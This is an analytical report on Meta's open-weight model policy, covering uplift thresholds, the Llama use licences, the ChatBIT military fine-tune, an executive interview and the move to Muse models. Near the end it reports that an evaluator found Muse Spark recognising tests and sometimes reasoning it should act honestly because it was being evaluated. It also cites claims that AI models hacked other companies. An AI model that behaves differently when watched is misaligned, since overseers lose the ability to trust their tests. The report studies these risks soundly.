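"Uniquely enable" was a very demanding test. Under the 2025 definition, a model met it only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model, so a dangerous model could escape the critical level merely because a rival had an equally dangerous one. The bar for "high" was lower, but Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with existing resources, including existing AI models. Each new release would then raise the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each add a little danger and pass while the total grew.

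The successor fixes much of this. A model can now reach the high level by contributing substantially, even if others could do the same. When Meta decides which catastrophes to include, it asks whether people could already cause them without general-purpose AI. The successor also largely answers the Center for AI Policy's objection, since Meta now says its assessments "typically" use the model before safety measures are applied. In 2025 it promised only to consider the tools an attacker might add.

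The safeguards Meta listed in 2025 included fine-tuning, filters against misuse, and blocking certain countries. These might be enough on Meta's own servers, but the first two do not constrain someone who has the weights, so Meta would have few ways to lower an open model's risk from high to moderate. If Meta follows the rule, it should often keep such a model closed. But neither version sets a numerical limit for uplift, and Meta's own executives, now the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, make the final judgment.

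Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta wanted to be sure open versions of its new models would not add new levels of safety risk, and that it planned to keep some parts proprietary. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that in August Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The successor framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated safety report.

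### What users may not do

After releasing the weights, Meta relies on a contract to limit how people use them. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids crime in general and many specific uses, including malware, unlicensed medical or legal practice, weapons development, disinformation, spam and fake reviews. It also forbids espionage and "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", as well as some uses that are not obviously wrong, such as operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Developers must tell their users about any known dangers of their systems.

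The policy applies to anyone who accesses or uses Llama 3. Users also agree not to let others break it, so a company that builds a tutoring app with the model agrees not to let its customers break the rules. The rules can change between versions. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* restricts companies based in the European Union from using the models that handle both images and text, although people there may use products built on them.

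Breaches of these rules are hard to detect. If a gang runs Llama on its own computer to write messages for a romance scam, Meta receives no record of the prompts, and the victims see only the messages, which rarely reveal what wrote them. Somebody who knows what the gang is doing would have to report it to the email address in Meta's policy. Meta could then go to court and end the gang's licence, which would require the gang to stop using Llama and delete its copies, but these measures would not deter people who already risk prison for fraud.

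An established company has more to lose, because losing the licence could close its product. The policy is most useful for such companies, since it gives honest ones clear limits and gives Meta grounds to act against careless ones. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), discussing the guide Meta published with Llama 2, said that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in the developers who built on the model, and that even well-meaning ones might struggle to foresee every abuse.

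### A Chinese military model built on Llama

Two weeks after Srinivasan's interview, Reuters reported a clear breach of the rule against military use. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described using Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, according to the Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024). The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that the researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on 100,000 military dialogues.

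The Japan Times identifies the model as Llama 2, while The Decoder calls it Llama-13B, the name of a first-generation model. The difference matters because anyone who downloaded Llama 2 from Meta accepted its terms, but the first Llama leaked, and someone who copied it from a file-sharing site may never have agreed to any terms.

Reuters found the project through a paper the researchers had published. Meta did not discover it by monitoring its users, and might never have known about it without the paper. The Decoder reports that Meta said military use broke its terms. But a contract gives an American company little practical power over a Chinese military institute, and Meta could not recall the weights. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that enforcing the ban "remains a challenge". William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone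 could keep China out of "the cookie jar", as quoted in Profit by Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. He was thinking of both open models and the close collaboration between Chinese and American scientists.

Meta's main reply was that the breach hardly mattered. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes its statement that the alleged role of one "outdated" American model was "irrelevant", since China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and its companies were releasing open models at least as fast. Meta may well have been right about the harm, since the model was old and small and Meyer found it unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT. But the reply only defends releasing the model and does not defend the policy. It repeats Meta's marginal-risk argument, which would not justify releasing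 a stronger model with no equal.

On November 4, within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and defence contractors. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for work such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is close to ChatBIT's purpose. Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a few days, so the announcement was probably not a response to the report. Meta's written policy prohibited military use for everyone, but the company was now allowing it for partners it had chosen. A licensor is entitled to make exceptions, and a company may reasonably prefer to help its own country's forces. In practice, though, the Chinese researchers had been able to use Llama without the permission that the American contractors had asked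 for.

Manohar Paluri, a vice president of generative AI engineering at Meta, was asked about safety at a *Fortune* conference in San Francisco on December 10, 2024. In *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*, Hays (2024) recalls the ChatBIT reports and writes that Paluri did not address safety and spoke instead about the benefits of openness. Paluri could have pointed to the uplift studies Meta had published that July.

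## His answers on regulation, trust and Meta's motives

Paluri skipped over safety in December 2024, but Srinivasan had faced harder questions on The TED AI Show two months earlier. Sidhu asked him whether Llama was really open source, whether open release weakened government oversight, why anyone should trust Meta, and what the company gained from its spending. His answers bear on safety because they concern who can check Meta's decisions and what might tempt the company to release a model it should withhold.

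### Whether Llama is open source

Sidhu suggested that Meta was really offering open weights and asked what it meant by "open source". Srinivasan answered with his comparison to Creative Commons. He said that for now the term meant access to the weights, together with Llama Stack, a set of open interfaces for building on the model. He added that Meta would be in the middle of the debate and try to shape it.

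Less than two weeks later, the Open Source Initiative published its own definition of open-source AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe it.

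Llama does not qualify. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which covered the newest models at the time of the interview, still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Anyone who trained another model on Llama's output and distributed it had to begin that model's name with "Llama", and every user had to follow the acceptable use policy. Gizmodo noted that Meta had also not fully disclosed its training data.

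The Open Source Initiative argued in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the problem was clear without the new definition, because Llama also failed the older one for software. Its licence discriminates between users and restricts what they may do. This is a good reply to Srinivasan's point that a model mixes software, data and weights. That mix may explain why people disagree about the training data, but it doesn't explain a limit on large companies, which would disqualify an ordinary program as well.

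However, the group overstated one complaint when it wrote that the newer licences exclude everyone in the European Union from using the model. With Llama 3.2 and later Llama 4, Meta withheld only the models that handle images as well as text.

Meta did not accept the new definition. "There is no single open source AI definition", its spokesperson Faith Eischen told The Verge, as quoted by OODA Loop. Srinivasan had said something similar, but his comparison with Creative Commons is an argument against Meta's use of the term "open source". Creative Commons gave its new licences for books and pictures a new name, whereas Meta kept the old name for its new licence.

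Some of the restrictions, such as the ban on weapons development, exist for safety. The Open Source Initiative's standard does not allow limits on how people use a model, so Meta could not meet it without giving up its rules against misuse. Preferring the rules is reasonable, even though they are hard to enforce. Srinivasan could have defended them as safety measures and called the models something other than open source. He was candid that the term was unsettled, but he never explained why Meta should keep using it in the meantime.

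### Governments and released models

Sidhu asked whether Meta had embraced openness partly to stay ahead of regulation, and whether a model with no central distributor was harder to oversee. Srinivasan did not address Meta's motive. He said of oversight that "in some ways, it's actually the opposite". He said a government that wants its own national model may already run Linux, the open operating system, and be comfortable with open software, so it comes to Meta. These conversations let Meta "educate policy makers" about why such technology should stay open.

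The meetings Srinivasan described give Meta access to officials, but they give officials no power over a model that Meta has already released. A ministry that runs Llama on its own servers controls only its own copy. If Meta uses the meetings to argue for keeping models open, it is lobbying, which is legitimate but is not oversight.

Three months before the interview, the US telecommunications agency NTIA gave an independent view in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency had received 332 comments, including Meta's. It found that developers who publish weights cannot withdraw them or moderate how people use them. The French company Mistral had released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

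The agency did not treat closed models as secure, because their users can also get around safeguards with clever prompts or by fine-tuning through an API. It added that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands may work better than against private copies.

NTIA nevertheless declined to recommend restrictions. It concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to limit access to some models later. It also proposed measuring how long open models take to match the best closed ones. If the gap were a year, for example, officials could watch how people used a closed model and decide what to do before an open equivalent appeared.

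NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence of a serious danger might emerge only after someone had built or released the model. If the model's weights were already public, a new rule could prevent later releases but could not undo that one. The report supports Meta's freedom to publish Llama in 2024, but it contradicts Srinivasan's answer about oversight.

He could have given a better answer by pointing out that government testers and academics can examine an open model without the company's permission, and that the company cannot change their copy while they are examining it. NTIA recommended that the government support such outside research. This would help officials learn about a model but not control it.

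### Trust in Meta

Sidhu's bluntest question was why people should trust Meta with the future of AI. He listed accusations that the company had influenced elections, misused personal data and spread misinformation while pursuing advertising revenue.

Srinivasan said that Meta had made its "fair share of mistakes" and had worked through them, but he did not name any. He argued that companies earn trust with good products that give people choice and control. He said that because Llama was open, the community could also see how Meta was building and deploying it, which should "ideally" restore some trust.

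He was partly right about how Meta builds Llama. Meta published a long technical report on Llama 3, including attacks that had worked against early versions. Anyone can also download the finished model and test Meta's claims about it, such as a claim that it refuses a certain request.

Meta described the training data as publicly available information but did not release it. In its comments to NTIA, Meta argued that sharing datasets could carry risks and that developers should share them less routinely than weights. SiliconANGLE (2024) pointed to a legal motive. The *New York Times* had reported that Meta acknowledged internally that the data included copyrighted material, and publishers and authors were suing the company. People cannot reliably tell from the weights whether Meta used their writing or personal information.

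His claim about deployment is weaker still. Earlier in the interview, he said that Meta's product teams fine-tune Llama and put customised versions into Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. They then improve the assistant using feedback from its users. A person who downloads Llama gets the general model and cannot learn from it how the assistant treats a teenager or what Meta stores from a conversation. Meta told NTIA that it gives these products extra layers of review, but outsiders cannot repeat those reviews.

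Sidhu's accusations were about how Meta had run its products. Open weights let people check some claims about a model, but they reveal little about the conduct that made people distrust the company.

### What Meta gains

When Sidhu asked how Meta measured the return on an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, Srinivasan did not name a measure, but he said the policy "isn't only altruistic" and listed some benefits. Outside developers find ways to run Llama more efficiently on different chips, which saves Meta money too. If someone connects Llama to an obscure database that Meta also needs, Meta can bring the work in-house. He also wanted Meta to control the technology in its own products, and he said that a good free model had forced competitors to cut their prices.

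This answer was frank and plausible. It also means that Meta had commercial reasons to release its models widely, since most of these benefits grow with the number of developers. That doesn't make its safety work insincere, but Srinivasan did not discuss what should happen when a model would benefit the business but may not be safe.

He also exaggerated how unusual Meta was when he said it was "the only organization that pre-trains and open sources". Only a few organisations can afford pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, but his claim was wrong as stated. NTIA had named Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI among the developers that had released weights. Meta's own CyberSecEval 3 paper had compared Llama with Qwen 2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

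Srinivasan knew that other developers were releasing models. When Sidhu mentioned Google's Gemma, he complained about companies that make a "token" open offering without committing to it. He later limited his claim to openness "at our scale", which is easier to defend. NTIA observed that the other developers did not always release their most advanced models.

The exaggeration matters because Meta's argument about marginal risk depended on equally capable open models already being available. If only Meta was releasing models as powerful as Llama, that argument would be much weaker, because each new release would give people something they could not get elsewhere. Srinivasan did not make the marginal-risk argument in the interview, so he did not contradict himself, but Meta cannot fully rely on both claims for the same model.

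### The promise that Llama would stay open

Srinivasan criticised token releases because developers need to know that a commitment will last. He imagined a hobbyist who spends nights and weekends building a tool on Llama and wants to be sure it will "be around for a while". He then committed that "Llama is going to stay open" and called this Meta's long-term strategy.

Near the end, Sidhu asked what excited him about the next decade and what worried him. Srinivasan said the two were closely linked. He expected future models to understand every medium that people use, to reason and plan as people do, and to act for their users. An assistant might start by buying concert tickets for his daughter, and later ones would act in the physical world. He worried about whether people would develop such powerful technology responsibly, with the right guardrails and in line with human needs.

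He did not connect this worry to the promise. A system that can plan and act could do much more harm in the wrong hands than one that only writes text, and Meta could not take it back once the weights were published. He named no ability that would lead Meta to stop publishing weights. If Llama was going to stay open whatever it became able to do, tests could lead Meta to improve or delay a release but not to cancel it.

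He may have meant only that Meta intended to keep releasing Llama models as long as they passed its tests. That would match the company's written position, which was more cautious than his words. In its comments to NTIA, Meta had accepted that some models should stay closed and suggested giving some highly advanced ones to researchers first so they could study the risks. Meta also wrote that business needs counted in the decision, and that a developer might keep a model closed because of its training cost. Hobbyists who relied on Srinivasan's promise would not have known about these conditions.

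### From Llama to Muse

Meta kept the promise for the next generation, releasing the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* retained the limit of 700 million users. That summer, the company reorganised its AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a July 2025 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. He did not say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release.

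The new lab's first model was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama. People could use it through Meta's own app and website, and Meta offered selected partners a private preview of an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. By October 2026, Meta had a mixture of open and closed models:

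| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open, under Meta's own licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gave neither safety nor business as a reason for withholding the weights, but said the model was within safe margins "given its deployment context". The qualification matters because Meta credited the model's refusals partly to filters around it, which a person who downloads a model can leave out. The other protections Meta listed, safety training and the removal of some material from the training data, would remain in a downloaded copy.

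Meta also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed, and that the model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. This makes tests before release less reassuring. Meta found early signs that this awareness affected a small number of its own tests, none concerning dangerous abilities, and decided that it was no reason to hold the model back. A company that hosts a model can correct such a judgment later, but not if it has published the weights.

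Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. The *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no limit on large companies and no list of prohibited uses. This resolves much of the Open Source Initiative's complaint about Llama's licence, but it also drops the kind of contractual safety rules that Meta had attached to Llama. Verdict reported that Meta had trained Glimmer partly on the outputs of Muse Spark and assessed it specifically for open release.

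Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day in favour of American open-source AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that he complained about US restrictions that help foreign laboratories. Critics told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had not fully reckoned with the risks. One critic, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three recent occasions when AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies.

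*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported in October that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder, its more advanced system, proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, cited security and performance as the reasons. Meta therefore no longer follows the policy Srinivasan described, under which its best model was open. Llama is still open in the narrow sense that people can download it, but the newest version on Meta's developer site is Llama 4. There is no public evidence of what part, if any, Srinivasan played in these decisions.

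That same month, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and for work as an agent. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for training it further. The model is an early form of the technology that Srinivasan said kept him up at night. He had also taken some comfort from the safeguards that cloud companies place around Llama, but Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on Apple desktop computers, where no cloud company would supply those safeguards.
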